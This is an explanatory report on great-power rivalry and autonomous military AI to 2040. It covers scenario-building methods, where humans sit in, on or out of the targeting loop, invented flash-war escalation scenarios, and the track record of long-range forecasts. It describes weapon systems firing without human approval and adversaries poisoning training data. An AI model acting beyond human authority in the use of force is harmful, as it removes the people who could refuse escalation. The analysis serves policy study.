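# Great-power rivalry and autonomous military AI to 2040: scenarios from controlled hybrid competition to total algorithmic warfare

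## The two futures and the terms they depend on

Great-power competition is the long contest among the strongest states, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia, for influence, technology and military advantage. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become part of it because armed forces are building AI into their sensors, command posts and weapons. In October 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by December an internal Pentagon memo had set deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Diplomats made less progress over the same period. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) describes a November agreement in Geneva that gives government experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous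 weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. If the great powers keep handing military decisions to machines, what kinds of rivalry could exist between them in 2040?

Controlled hybrid competition and total algorithmic warfare are the two ends of the range of possible futures. In the first, great powers use cyber, economic, informational and limited military pressure but keep it below open war and keep humans in charge of the most serious decisions. In the second, they fight openly across all domains with systems that choose and act faster than humans can follow. Both names are descriptive labels, not terms from anyone's theory. Published studies use other names for similar ranges of scenarios. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova 2026), a foresight study for the Atlantic Council think tank, includes "guarded opportunism" and a "brave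 new world". *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part IV* (Cuomo, Jensen and Whyte 2023) describes an ideal 2040 for the US military after three less favorable ones.

*New Problems in Hybrid Warfare* places hybrid warfare in the area of adversarial relations between war and peace, which other writers call the grey zone. In the digital part of this zone, the Atlantic Council's *Alternate Cybersecurity Futures* finds near-constant espionage, sabotage and influence operations, all beneath the threshold of armed conflict. NATO (2024) expects strategic competitors to engage "across a blurred continuum of competition", which makes it hard to draw a line that both sides will respect.

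### One incident, played out twice

Take an invented incident. One night in 2040 forty small drones without markings approach an island that one great power garrisons and another claims.

Under controlled hybrid competition, the garrison's software sorts the radar tracks, estimates that the drones took off from a fishing vessel sixty kilometres away and ranks the responses. The duty officer picks jamming. A dozen drones drop into the sea and the rest turn back. Her commander wants to board the vessel, but the defence minister refuses and calls the other capital, where an official denies everything. Over the following weeks, an undersea cable near the island breaks, customs officers hold up the claimant's cargo, and each government leaks footage that makes the other look reckless. The peace is ugly, but nobody has fired on a crewed ship, and every step that could have led to war went before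 someone who could refuse it.

Under total algorithmic warfare, the same forty drones meet a defence network with standing authority to fire. Within two seconds the network classes them as an attack. It shoots and passes the vessel's coordinates to a missile battery that has the same authority. The claimant's network detects the missile launch and classes it as the start of a campaign. It jams satellites, cuts power to a naval port and strikes the battery and the mainland radars that guide it. By the time the two defence ministers reach a telephone, both countries have lost ships and hundreds of people, and neither minister knows who sent the drones. A flash war is a chain reaction of this kind, too quick for anyone to interrupt. It is one way to enter total algorithmic warfare, the wider condition of open fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace at a pace that machines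 set. That fighting could last for months, however it began.

### Intensity and delegation

The two futures differ in how intense the rivalry is and in how much the rivals delegate, which means giving a machine the authority to make a military decision that a person used to make. These are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations, which planners call a scenario matrix. The other two combinations are also quite conceivable.

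Suppose the dispute over the island leads to an invasion, and two navies sink each other's ships for months. In the first week, a spoofed targeting system hits a hospital ship, and both governments stop letting weapons fire without an officer's approval. The war remains intense even though humans approve every strike, just as the two world wars killed people on the largest scale without software.

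The rivalry could also stay below the threshold of war, with no shots fired and machines running most of it. Software agents on each side would probe the other's power grids and ports around the clock, choose their own targets, plant malicious code and repair what the rival's agents had damaged, while officials read a weekly summary. *How to Think About Modern Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, already describes conflict in cyberspace as constant. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapon systems, does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities. The best-known American policy on autonomous weapons would therefore not restrict such agents, though the exemption does not prove that they already run unattended.

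The distinction between the questions matters in practice because a treaty that limited delegation would not resolve the dispute over the island, and better relations between the rivals might leave every automated battery switched on. But the two questions affect each other. War shortens the time for decisions and breaks the radio links people use to supervise machines, so more intense fighting pushes commanders to delegate more.

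Escalation pushes in the opposite direction. Kunertova, following a 2008 RAND study, defines it as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold one or more of the participants consider significant. The threshold therefore depends on who is judging. The garrison commander may regard shooting down unmarked drones as routine, while the claimant may regard it as the first shot of a war. If the commander did not expect the claimant to see it that way, the escalation is inadvertent.

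The experts at Kunertova's workshop gave a mixed answer on whether delegation makes this likelier. They judged that using AI in an attack is not escalatory in itself, since governments respond to the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, but that the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI systems can raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. This is only the informed opinion of one group discussing a hypothetical attack in a closed meeting in Washington. It does support treating intensity and delegation as distinct, because on this view a heavily automated attack that harms nobody may be less escalatory than a manually aimed one that kills a crew.

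### Algorithmic warfare and what it runs on

Algorithmic warfare is warfare in which data-processing software shapes or makes decisions about sensing, targeting, command and attack. This definition is broad enough to include a war in which software finds the targets but an officer approves every strike. Algorithmic warfare therefore occurs in both futures, and only its total form is specific to the more extreme one. Kunertova, drawing on work by Ingvild Bode and colleagues, uses a narrower definition that includes a trend in which people do less of the fighting because armed forces bring automation, autonomy and AI into it.

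Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense under President Obama and briefly under President Trump, did much to spread the term "algorithmic warfare". He is known for the Third Offset Strategy, an effort to restore the American lead in conventional arms. In an essay on great-power war, Work forecast that algorithmic warfare, which some analysts call "hyper war", would dominate such wars in 20 to 25 years. He wrote the essay after leaving office in 2017, so the forecast period begins in about 2037 at the earliest, and 2040 falls near the start of that period or before it.

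The forecast is less about removing humans than its reputation might suggest. Work expected AI to enter battle in three forms. People would use machines to make better decisions, people would control large numbers of unmanned systems, and machines would team up with other machines, often as swarms. He called the whole "human-machine collaborative battle networks", and only the swarms can operate without a person. He stressed tempo, and in Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) he again tied success in battle to making algorithmically aided decisions faster. In *Algorithmic Warfare And Human-Machine Collaborative Battle Networks* he described the change as the next evolutionary step for such networks, with results that might prove revolutionary. Work also advocated the programme whose importance he was predicting, which is a reason to treat the dates with some caution.

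Military AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power. On the island, the data are radar echoes and camera images that people have labelled as drone, gull or fishing boat. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model sorts most of these examples correctly. Training requires the computing power of large data centres, and the finished model also needs computing power each time it classifies a new echo. Classification may have to run on a small chip inside a drone or a radar cabin, because the link to the data centre is among the first things an enemy would jam.

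An adversary can also attack each input, by slipping mislabelled examples into the data, stealing the weights, or cutting a data centre's electricity and cooling. An attacker may not need to break in. Kunertova notes that armed forces mostly train their models on synthetic data or on earlier wars, which may not fit the current war, so an enemy who does something new can confuse the models. Her experts ranked computing power as the least vulnerable of the three inputs and thought the people using the system were more vulnerable than any of the three.

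Those people meet military AI in two main forms. A decision-support system, such as the software that ranked responses for the duty officer, analyses data and recommends actions or targets to a person. An autonomous weapon system, such as the battery that fired on the vessel, selects and engages targets without further human action once activated. AI and autonomy are also distinct. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) treats autonomy as a capability that AI enables, but simple machines can be autonomous without any AI. A naval mine, for example, selects its ship with a magnetic sensor.

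In public debate, "autonomous weapon" has two senses. The American definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces, expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic drew its red line at "fully autonomous" weapons, which would select and engage targets with no human involvement. A supervised missile battery is an autonomous weapon in the first sense but not the second. There is even more room for confusion between rival states, and American and Chinese experts who have met since 2019 decided to write parallel lists of terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American list.

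### In, on and out of the loop

Analysts usually describe how much a military has delegated to machines by where a person stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle of detecting, deciding and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets, and no person can intervene in time.

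Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. According to a Bloomberg report, which NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop", looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and allows that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", which leaves open who decides what is critical.

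A warship's automatic missile defence is the oldest case that does not fit neatly into the three positions. CNAS (2021), a study from another Washington think tank, traces the push to automate air defence back to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. The Department of Defense directive of 2012 permitted human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for manual control, provided that the weapons did not select humans as targets. The crew is formally on the loop, but whether it can supervise in practice depends on how many missiles arrive and how quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile appears 25 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second, which leaves about 83 seconds. If the operator needs 15 seconds to notice the alarm and reach the override, and 20 seconds to judge each contact, she can judge three missiles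 before the first arrives. In a salvo of twelve, she cannot judge most of them, so the same crew with the same equipment has moved from on the loop to out of it. Few people object, because the crew chose when to switch the system on and it shoots only at incoming weapons.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. An officer approves the launch, the area and the type of target, such as radar vehicles, but not the particular vehicle, which may arrive an hour later. She has approved "each use of force", and is therefore in the loop, only if the launch counts as the use of force rather than the dive. A video link with an abort button would put her on the loop, but jamming the link in mid-flight would remove her from it. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, the 2012 directive barred it from selecting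 and engaging any target that an authorised person had not already selected. The rule is clear, but in a heavily jammed war the enemy could use a transmitter to defeat any munition that has to give up when its link fails.

The officer who approves machine-chosen targets in seconds is a harder case than either of the previous two. She uses a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, and nothing happens without her consent, so by definition she is in the loop. Suppose, again for illustration, that she spends 20 seconds on each target and that a proper check of the intelligence would take ten minutes. She approves 180 targets an hour but could have properly checked only six. For the other 174, her approval adds little beyond a signature. People tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which is called automation bias, and time pressure makes it worse. The software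 has also narrowed her choice before she begins. Kunertova observes that decision-support tools highlight some options and obscure others, so the officer can reject a target on her screen but cannot easily notice one that the software left out.

One remedy is to divide the loop into separate decisions. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) proposes this for negotiations, where Washington and Beijing could agree on human control over certain parts of the loop even if they cannot agree on all of it. The same approach helps describe individual systems. On the warship, people decide when the system runs and what class of object it may hit, and the machine picks the individual missile. With the loitering munition, a person sets the area and the duration, and the machine picks the vehicle. In the targeting cell, the machine searches, identifies and ranks, and a person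 makes the final click. The targeting cell may have delegated more of the judgment about whether a particular object is lawful and sensible to destroy than the warship has, although it is the only one of the three with a human plainly in the loop.

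## How scenarios are built and how far they can be trusted

The two versions of the island incident are scenarios. Each is an internally consistent account of how a future could come about, not a claim that it will. A forecast would assign a probability to a precise event, such as a 3% chance that one great power sinks another's crewed warship before 2030. In a wargame, people would play the garrison commander, the ministers and their opponents, and the outcome would depend on how they acted against one another, so even the designer could not know it beforehand. A plan, such as buying jammers for the garrison, commits people and money, and it assumes something about the future even if nobody has written the assumption down. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, from the foreign-policy group fp21, goes further and treats every policy as a claim about how the future will unfold.

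Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman argue in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a paper from the think tank RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, that scenarios let policymakers imagine abrupt changes and practice making hard trade-offs but don't show which future is more likely. Forecasts give probabilities, but only for questions so narrow that the answers are of little use by themselves.

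### Where the methods came from

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, pioneered scenario analysis in the 1960s, according to the literature review in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). Nobody had data on nuclear war, so Kahn described how one might unfold. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell then made the technique famous. Its planners had considered a supply shock before the oil crisis of 1973, and Shell came through it much better than its competitors. Peter Schwartz, who later led scenario work at Shell, did much to popularise the practice of combining two uncertain drivers, each with two possible outcomes, to produce four scenarios. Academics call the approach that grew out of Kahn's and Shell's work "intuitive logics" because it relies more on informed judgement than on calculation.

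A French school developed separately. Bertrand de Jouvenel wrote in the 1960s of *futuribles*, the many futures still possible from the present, and Michel Godet later added formal tools for sorting them. Both stressed that the future depends partly on what people decide now. A Shell planner would typically ask what the company had to be ready for, while a planner in the French tradition would also ask which future was worth working towards.

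Jim Dator, at the University of Hawaii, sorted stories about the future into four generic kinds, which planners can apply to any subject without choosing axes. The U.S. *Air Force Global Futures Report* (2023) used a modified version of his method to describe 2040. In continued growth, a trend continues on its present course. In constraint, it runs into limits. In transformation, it shifts abruptly to a new course. In collapse, the system fails to adapt or destroys itself.

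The trend towards automatic air defence would develop differently under each of Dator's four categories. Under continued growth, more batteries each year fire without human approval. Under constraint, a treaty or a run of accidents stops the spread. Under transformation, a new kind of weapon makes the batteries pointless, and under collapse, the supply of chips fails and armies go back to manual crews. The categories are not judgements about which outcome is good, and they do not match neatly with the two futures considered here. The Air Force's continued-growth world, for example, combines fiercer great-power competition with a United Nations treaty that requires humans in or on the loop.

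### From trends to four stories

The standard procedure starts with a wide scan for signs of change. The Air Force team collected these from open sources and sorted them into seven categories: policy, economics, society, technology, life sciences, the military and cognition. A single sighting is a weak signal, a series of sightings over time is a trend, and a powerful, stable, long-term trend, such as demographic change, is a structural force. For example, one navy's test of a battery that fires without approval would be a weak signal, and similar tests by three navies over five years would be a trend. The team warned against extending trends in straight lines, because trends affect one another.

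Planners next turn the trends into a list of drivers, the forces that shape which future occurs. In *AI amid the US-China Rivalry*, Colmenares-Zapata (2025) examined political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal factors and identified drivers such as international alliances, investment in AI, autonomous systems and the regulation of autonomous weapons.

Scenario builders then rank the drivers by importance and uncertainty. Only a driver that is both important and uncertain can separate one story from another. The ageing of a rival's population is important for its army in 2040 but fairly predictable, so it belongs in the background of all four stories. The colour of next year's uniforms is uncertain but makes no difference. Agachi and colleagues point out that this matches what forecasters call the value of information, which is highest when an answer is in doubt and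 would change what someone does.

Scenario writers take two of the top-ranked drivers as axes and give each two possible outcomes, which produces a matrix with four cells. Colmenares-Zapata crossed digital manipulation with the militarisation of space to produce four scenarios for 2050, including one with fierce rivalry in cyberspace and peace in orbit. The writers then write a story for each cell that explains who acted, in what order, and why nobody stopped them. If a story depends on a government ignoring its own interests for ten years, they have to explain why it would or start again.

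Scenarios are more useful with signposts, which are observable events that would show which scenario the world is moving toward. Agachi and colleagues break each scenario into drivers, divide those into smaller drivers and signals, and turn the signals into questions with clear answers. Forecasters estimate the probability of each answer, and planners revise the scenarios when the probabilities change or something unexpected happens.

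A good signpost is an event that is much more likely on one path than on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a great power letting a coastal battery fire on crewed ships without approval by 2030 is 60% if the world is heading for total algorithmic warfare and 15% if it is heading for controlled hybrid competition. Seeing this happen should multiply the odds in favour of the first path by four (60 divided by 15), so if the two paths were equally likely before, the odds are now four to one. Higher spending on military AI might be 95% likely on one path and 90% likely on the other, so seeing it would multiply the odds by only about 1.06. Many headlines that people take as signs of what is coming are similarly weak signposts.

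Finally, planners test each policy against all four scenarios to see where it fails. A rule that an officer must approve every shot may prevent a disaster in one scenario and leave a garrison with jammed communications defenceless in another.

### Experts, consistency checks and other variants

Much of this depends on expert opinion, which planners can collect in several ways. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior analyst to disagree with a general. Régnier's abacus, which Colmenares-Zapata used to rank drivers, asks experts to mark their judgements on a colour scale. Laid out in a grid, the colours show at a glance where the experts agree and disagree. An average would hide such a split, because five experts who call a driver decisive and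 five who call it irrelevant produce the same mean as ten who call it moderately important.

Neither technique can give experts knowledge they lack. Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that invalid probability judgements are common where experts have little background data or feedback on past outcomes. War between great powers that use autonomous weapons is an extreme case, since no expert has had feedback on one. *Eliciting expert knowledge for anticipation* points out that human judgement also enters every other stage of the work, including the choice of scenario method.

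Consistency analysis rules out combinations of outcomes that cannot occur together. Three drivers with two outcomes each give eight combinations: rivalry is bounded or unbounded, a person must approve each strike or need not, and radio links to distant weapons hold or fail. If strikes need approval and the links fail, the force cannot fire the weapons, so an analyst might mark those two outcomes as incompatible for any side that keeps fighting with such weapons. This removes two of the eight combinations. Ten such drivers give 1,024 combinations, and analysts use software to discard the impossible ones.

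Cross-impact analysis replaces the yes-or-no test with probabilities. Experts estimate how likely each development is, then how much each would raise or lower the chance of the others if it occurred. A jamming breakthrough, for instance, might raise the chance that commanders delegate firing decisions from 40% to 70%.

Backcasting is used to work out what must have happened earlier for a chosen future to come about. For a verified limit on autonomous weapons to be working in 2040, inspectors would need several years of practice, which might put the treaty's entry into force at about 2035 and the start of real negotiations at about 2030. The expert work that governments agreed to in Geneva in November 2026 runs for two years, so the dates are tight but possible. They are only illustrative, but working backwards reveals a deadline that is easy to miss when a scenario is written forwards from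 the present.

Some planners use fiction to explore military and technological scenarios. August Cole and P.W. Singer, who wrote the 2015 novel *Ghost Fleet* about a future great-power war, have argued for this approach, and the Atlantic Council has highlighted their case. A novelist has to decide what a tired officer does when the screen goes blank, a detail that someone drawing a trend chart can leave out. Readers also remember novels, which has both benefits and drawbacks.

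### When the two axes move together

The scenario matrix crosses "rivalry bounded or unbounded" with "humans kept or removed". If each outcome has a probability of 0.5 and the axes are independent, meaning that the outcome on one doesn't change the probabilities on the other, each cell has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

As the previous section explained, war shortens the time for decisions and cuts the links people use to supervise machines, so rivalry and human control may not be independent. Suppose that bounded and unbounded rivalry are equally likely, and that the probability of human control being removed is 80% if rivalry is unbounded and 20% if it is bounded. Each cell's probability is the probability of its kind of rivalry multiplied by the probability of its kind of control given that rivalry. Total algorithmic warfare and controlled hybrid competition each get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4,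 and the other two cells each get 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

| Combination (all probabilities illustrative) | Independent axes | Linked axes | Linked axes, unbounded rivalry at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded rivalry, humans removed (total algorithmic warfare) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Unbounded rivalry, humans kept | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Bounded rivalry, humans removed | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Bounded rivalry, humans kept (controlled hybrid competition) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

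Linked axes thus leave two main futures, so it is fair to give those the most attention. But presenting only those two omits the remaining cells, which together hold a fifth of the total probability in this example. If the link were weaker, with conditional probabilities of 60% and 40% instead of 80% and 20%, each of the two omitted cells would hold a fifth.

The last column of the table keeps the strong link but lowers the probability of unbounded rivalry to 0.2. Quiet rivalry run by machines, in which software agents attack power grids while officials read summaries, is then exactly as likely as total algorithmic warfare. Rivals have less reason to delegate to machines in bounded rivalry than in a war, but bounded rivalry is so much more likely that the two effects cancel out. A government that prepared only for controlled hybrid competition and total algorithmic warfare would be unprepared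 for this scenario.

The calculation does not show which axis drives the other. The same four numbers fit whether war pushes commanders to delegate or delegation starts the war. The difference matters for policy because limits on delegation would do much more to prevent war if delegation is the cause.

### Why detail misleads

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, even though detailed stories usually feel more plausible than vague ones. Suppose the path to a flash war has five steps: the drones arrive, the network misreads them, the battery fires, the rival's network responds, and no minister intervenes in time. If the steps are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. A reader who finds every step convincing will tend to estimate it at well above one in three, an error psychologists call the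 conjunction fallacy.

Detailed scenarios can lead even experts to overestimate probabilities. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts over almost 20 years. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small ideas and revise them more readily. The foxes were better forecasters. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise in which Tetlock asked some of the experts whether Quebec would leave Canada. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 1.0, as they should. When Tetlock split the question into branches with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes. The total should still have been 1.0,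 because only one branch could come true.

Scaling the numbers back to 1.0 did not return the foxes to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, adds that imagining a scenario raised its perceived likelihood more for experts than for non-specialists, and more for stories of change than for stories in which things stay as they are. Both effects make anyone who writes about autonomous war in 2040 especially likely to overestimate the likelihood of their scenarios. However, LeCompte says there is only limited evidence that scenario exercises reduce accuracy. LeCompte also reports that experts remembered their own earlier forecasts somewhat more honestly after working through scenarios about conditions that had really existed.

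Defenders of scenarios can reply that a cell is more probable than any single story in it. Total algorithmic warfare could arise through the island, a cyberattack on a satellite, or an invasion that begins with human approval at every step. If three such stories were independent and each had a probability of 0.33, the chance that at least one came true would be about 0.70. This is a good reply, but the same reasoning applies to the peaceful cells. A practical safeguard is to assign probabilities to the cells before anyone writes the stories, and to revise those probabilities only in response to evidence, not because a story is well written.

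### Authors, tests and vivid threats

The choice of axes determines which questions the scenarios can answer. Colmenares-Zapata's matrix separates its four worlds by cyberspace and outer space, not by human control over weapons. An analyst with different concerns would have built different scenarios from the same list of drivers. *A Critical View Of NATO’s Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* criticizes official work on the same grounds and calls on NATO to bring more varied worldviews and more transparent techniques into its foresight.

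Planners can publish the full ranking of drivers, so that outsiders can see which came third, and build a second matrix with different axes. More ambitiously, Heath and Lane (2019), in *Science-Based Scenario Design*, propose that military planners base the political side of a scenario on social science findings about how conflicts start and escalate. They acknowledge that much of this research is not yet in a form defence planners can easily use. Dator's four futures avoid the choice of axes, but someone still has to decide which trends go into each. All these methods make the author's influence easier to see and dispute but do not remove it.

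Critics also complain that scenarios cannot be proved wrong. If war does not come by 2040, defenders of the total algorithmic warfare scenario can say it was only ever a possibility. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) answer this by combining plausible futures with judgements about how probable they are. They do so through "question clusters", which Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview with Scoblic, describes as groups of testable hypotheses that forecasters take from a scenario. For the island, the questions might be whether a rival will move automatic batteries to disputed coasts by 2029, whether the two defence ministries will still have a working hotline, and whether either side will publish a rule on when software may fire.

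Question clusters improve scenarios by making the early years testable. They are less useful for testing the later years, since every question about 2029 could resolve in line with the scenario and the rivals could still settle their dispute in 2035. Forecasters also tend to choose questions they can resolve from public information, so they are likely to leave out the rules for automatic fire, which armed forces keep secret.

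The objection with the highest stakes is that a frightening scenario may help bring about what it describes. If one great power expects its rival to automate, it automates first, and the rival takes this as proof of its own fears. Vivid military predictions have misled before. In 1921 the Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet expected the sight of a single enemy aeroplane to cause a formidable panic. As War on the Rocks' *The Futures Problem* notes, air power rarely proved decisive alone, and even the aircraft that dropped the atomic bombs on Japan flew from islands that amphibious forces had captured.

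People who run such exercises can be influenced by them too. In the paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the three lead facilitators of *Intelligence Rising*, a game about a race for advanced AI, set out the lessons they drew, with an independent party's help, from 43 sessions between 2020 and 2024. They had become significantly more worried that fear over AI could lead to direct military conflict. Rapid improvement in real AI systems may account for part of the change, but so may the almost 200 hours they spent watching players compete in a game designed around a race. They also came to see an agreement that guarantees each government's autonomy as critical to a good outcome. Vivid stories can therefore strengthen the case for restraint as well as for racing, and much depends on whether the author shows how one government's precautions look to its rival.

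### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Evidence that scenarios improve decisions is thin. Shell's success in 1973 is the standard example, but a single case cannot show how the company would have done without scenarios. The evidence on forecasting is better. In a later tournament, Tetlock and his colleagues trained forecasters in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development, for less than an hour a year. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this a rare case of training that helped people overcome their biases. The scenario training covered drivers, assumptions and best and worst cases, but it also taught forecasters to make their probabilities add up to 100%. This last lesson may explain why a little scenario thinking helped here while elaborate branching did harm in the Quebec exercise, though the two studies differed in too many ways to be sure.

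Few researchers have tested political forecasts over periods as long as the one to 2040. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2022), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts covered which countries would become declared nuclear powers and which borders would change. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

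On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057, so expertise helped. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful. Errors on borders also grew about two and a half times faster with time than errors on nuclear weapons. The samples were tiny, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, of whom 4 and 11 counted as nuclear specialists. Tetlock and colleagues had also deliberately picked slow-moving subjects on which forecasters stood a chance. The study shows that some political questions are predictable 25 years ahead, but it provides little evidence of how many.

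Tetlock and colleagues also point out that people tend to underestimate how quickly a small yearly risk builds up, which matters for any scenario with a date. If an event has the same probability *f* each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a flash war between great powers is 2% a year. Over the 14 years from 2026 to 2040, the cumulative risk is 1 − 0.98^14, or about 25%.

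The most encouraging results concern military technology. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, puts the accuracy of such forecasts at "76% or better", depending on how an accurate forecast is defined. Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, has also defended long-range forecasts elsewhere, and War on the Rocks published the claim that they are right 70 to 80% of the time even 30 years ahead.

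An earlier study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), assessed 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sets of writings, nearly all from the 1990s. Twelve of the statements came from a novel by Ralph Peters, a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements that fell within their fields from 0 (entirely false) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as real if any developed country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally.

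The average score was 0.76. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81%) were at least half right, and 72 (89%) pointed to research that was still active and promising. Forecasts about information averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for forecasts about physical effects. Sensing scored 0.95, cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, and command and control 0.81, while weapons that hit targets in direct view scored 0.50. Kott and Perconti cite an older study with a similar pattern, in which forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were about 80% right on computers and communications and less than 50% right on everything else.

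These figures are impressive, but they overstate the forecasters' accuracy in several ways. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge, and when a writer said something was possible if research went well, they scored it as a prediction that it would exist. All the judges worked for the US Army, though each scored independently. The study also did not count technologies that appeared without anyone having predicted them, so a forecaster could get full marks while missing the technology that decides a war. Kott and Perconti themselves consider this omission a profound limitation.

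Kott and Perconti also scored forecasts more leniently on timing than the 2013 study with which they contrast their result, in which only 14% of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead came true. That study counted a forecast as correct only if the error in the predicted date was within 30% of the forecast's length, so a 20-year forecast could be at most six years out in either direction. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* adds that past forecasting exercises rarely allow a comparison with a simple baseline. Predicting better sensors, faster computers and more drones in 1995 did not take much insight, so without a baseline it is hard to tell whether the 76% reflects skill or easy questions.

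Even at face value, the 76% applies only to whether a technology would exist. Kott and Perconti deliberately excluded how widely armies would adopt it, because adoption depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. The scenario matrix, however, depends on adoption. Software that can fire weapons without approval will almost certainly exist in many forms by 2040, since simple versions already do, so its existence cannot distinguish the two futures. Whether governments switch it on, and how intense their rivalry is when they do, are political questions that may be harder to forecast than the nuclear questions on which Tetlock's specialists did well. A nuclear programme needs reactors or enrichment plants that outsiders can often detect years in advance, while a government could remove a battery's need for approval with a software update that satellites could not detect.

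## What published scenarios for 2035 to 2050 say

Four published sets of scenarios address the political questions that forecasts of military technology leave open. The newest is Kunertova's March 2026 study, an Atlantic Council project conducted with and funded by NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. It covers the next decade, to about 2036. The U.S. Air Force's futures office produced the service's report on 2040, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the service wanted planners and wargame designers to use it. Colmenares-Zapata, who teaches international relations in Quito, looked ahead to 2050 on behalf of small countries that are affected by the US-China rivalry but cannot control it. The oldest set, the U.S. National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040*, is part of the council's 2021 Global Trends report.

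Kunertova scanned open sources, interviewed experts, tested her assumptions at a closed workshop and then built a matrix. One axis is whether AI gives the countries that adopt it a real strategic advantage. The other is whether adoption makes an adversary feel threatened enough to build new countermeasures or change what it treats as escalation. The Air Force ran six workshops and online groups, and asked participants to push each trend to an extreme. Colmenares-Zapata based a ranking of drivers on the opinions of experts chosen for their research and reputation, but does not report how many took part.

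| Set | Written for | Basis of the futures | Horizon | Machine decision-making | Judged likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunertova | NATO | Matrix of AI's military effect and the adversary's threat perception | About 2036 | Ranges from existing rules of engagement to flash wars between autonomous systems | Guarded opportunism |
| U.S. Air Force | Air Force planners | Dator's four archetypes | 2040 | Ranges from a treaty that keeps people in or on the loop to weapons that select their own targets | None |
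| Colmenares-Zapata | Small states | Matrix of digital manipulation and the militarisation of space | 2050 | No future specifies who approves the use of force | None |
| National Intelligence Council | US policymakers | Three questions: how severe global challenges become, how states and others engage with the world, and what states prioritise | 2040 | Not among the questions that shaped the futures | None |

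Only Kunertova ranks her futures by likelihood. She considers guarded opportunism the most plausible, brave new world less likely but more dangerous, and a fourth case, AI fatigue, the least likely. She gives no probabilities, and her conclusion calls guarded opportunism the most likely "near-term" path, so her ranking is weak evidence about 2040. The ranking also suits the organisation that funded her work, because guarded opportunism is the future in which NATO gains from AI and can manage the risks with good engineering. Cuomo, Jensen and Whyte wrote four futures for the US military that differ in how well it fares, but they don't rank them by likelihood.

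### Rivalry that stays below open war

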